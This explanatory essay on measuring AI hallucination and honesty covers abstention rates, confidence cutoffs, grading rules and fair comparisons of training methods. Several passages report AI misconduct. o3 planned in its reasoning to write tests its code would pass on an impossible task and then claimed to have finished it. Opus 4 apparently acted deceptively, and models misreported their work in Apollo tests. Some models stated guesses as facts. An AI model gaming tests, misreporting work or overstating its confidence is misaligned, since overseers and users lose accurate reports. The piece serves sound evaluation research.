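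For long answers, the error rate may be a share of claims instead of questions. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 with web search was wrong in nearly a third of "cases" on HalluHard, but most of those cases were single claims within an answer.

Even a large improvement is hard to interpret without an abstention rate. *Enterprise AI Hallucinations Now Have Layered Controls* (Blake, 2026) reports second-hand that GPT-6.1 Terra reduced factual error rates from 53.6% to 16.7% in OpenAI's internal tests. That drop could come from more accurate answers, more abstentions or shorter responses. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini had a lower error rate than o4-mini by a similarly large margin, even though it answered slightly fewer questions correctly.

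### Errors, guesses and lies

None of these metrics measures honesty directly. In the joint exercise with Anthropic, OpenAI defined lying as giving information that the model knows to be false. Few wrong answers on a test like SimpleQA are likely to fit that definition, because the model usually doesn't know the right answer. Many may instead be guesses that the model doesn't know are false but presents with more certainty than it has.

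Suppose three models each answer 100 questions in a flat, confident tone, and each gets 60 right and 40 wrong.

| Model | Confidence in its answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% in all 100 | 60 of 100 |
| B | 60% in all 100 | 60 of 100 |
| C | 100% in 50, 20% in the other 50 | 50 of 50, then 10 of 50 |

The three models score the same on every metric in this section, but A is sincere and overconfident, while C presented 50 guesses as facts. Ten of those guesses happened to be right, and accuracy counts them as knowledge. If stating a guess as fact is dishonest, it is equally dishonest when the guess turns out to be right, so a measure of honesty would have to count all 50.

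Telling the models apart requires a confidence level for each answer. A researcher could then count the flat statements each model made while its confidence was below a cutoff. With a cutoff of 50%, the count is 0 for A and B and 50 for C. With a cutoff of 75%, it is 0 for A, 100 for B and 50 for C. The researcher has to choose the cutoff, just as they would have to choose the penalty in a scoring rule, and should report results for several cutoffs.

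Confidence is hard to measure because different measures can disagree. Damani and colleagues trained a model only for correct answers, and its word probabilities showed uncertainty that its stated confidence did not. This is some evidence that the model expressed more confidence than it had, although it may have had no way to put its uncertainty into words.

Test instructions can also rule out an honest hedge. The AA-Omniscience prompt asks for only the answer, with no explanation, so a model that is 60% sure must either answer without expressing doubt or decline. If it hedges anyway, its score depends on the grader. In one example from Jackson and colleagues, a model says it doesn't know who devised a thought experiment about fake barns but names two candidates, one of whom is correct. Their grader counts this as an abstention, whereas SimpleQA marks a wrong answer as incorrect even if the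 model hedges.

Some of the necessary data already exists because the Intelligence Index includes HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 hard questions whose prompt asks the model for a confidence score with every answer. Artificial Analysis reports scores for correct answers on this test, but the same responses could be used to measure how often each model was confident and wrong.

A chain of thought sometimes gives more direct evidence of a lie. In one task OpenAI describes, o3 had to sort a million integers in under a millisecond. In its reasoning, o3 wrote that this was unrealistic and planned to write tests that its code would pass. It then claimed to have completed the task. This kind of evidence is easier to find for some models than for others. OpenAI found o3 very explicit when it planned to lie, while Opus 4 seemed to avoid such language even when it behaved deceptively.

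Guessing and deceiving appeared to be separate tendencies in the same exercise. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, put the models through 13 simulated tasks that tempted them to break a rule or misreport their work. o3 and Sonnet 4 did so least often overall, but on factual questions o3 answered almost everything while Sonnet 4 refused a large share. The comparison is rough because the tasks were artificial and the developers had designed most of them to catch OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. It is still a good reason not to treat a hallucination rate as a measure of general honesty.

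### Comparing outcome-trained and preference-tuned models

The joint exercise can't show whether outcome-based training makes models less honest than preference tuning does. OpenAI ran the Claude models with reasoning turned on in most tests, so the widest gap it found, in how often the Claude models and o3 refused to answer, was between reasoning models from two companies. GPT-4o and o3 are closer to the right comparison, but they differ in more than the type of training, and their ranking reverses between OpenAI's two tests of facts about people.

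A fair comparison would train one copy of the same pretrained model with each method. It would report how many right, partly right and wrong answers each copy gave to the same questions, and how often it abstained, because a reader can calculate every metric in this section from those four counts. Two of the counts are not enough if the denominator is unclear, as in the o3 card. Results for each question would also show whether the outcome-trained copy answers more questions or gives worse answers to the questions that both copies attempt.

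The researchers should give both copies the same prompt and test it with and without permission to abstain, because Zhao and colleagues found that this wording can matter more than the length of thinking. If the score penalizes wrong answers, the prompt should state the penalty, and the report should cover a range of penalties. A ranking that holds at every penalty from 0.1 to 3 is evidence about the training, whereas one that reverses at 0.7 mostly reflects how bad the researchers think a wrong answer is.

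To assess honesty, the researchers would also have to measure both copies' confidence in the same way and record how firmly each words its answers. This matters especially for preference tuning, because human raters may like a confident tone whether or not the model has grounds for it. If so, the preference-tuned copy could give the same answers as the outcome-trained one and still misrepresent its confidence more often.

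Evaluations of long answers should report the number of claims as well as the error rate per claim, and they should sort refusals by reason. Otherwise, they would count Sonnet 4's refusal to name a wedding venue as an admission of ignorance, when the model may have known the answer.
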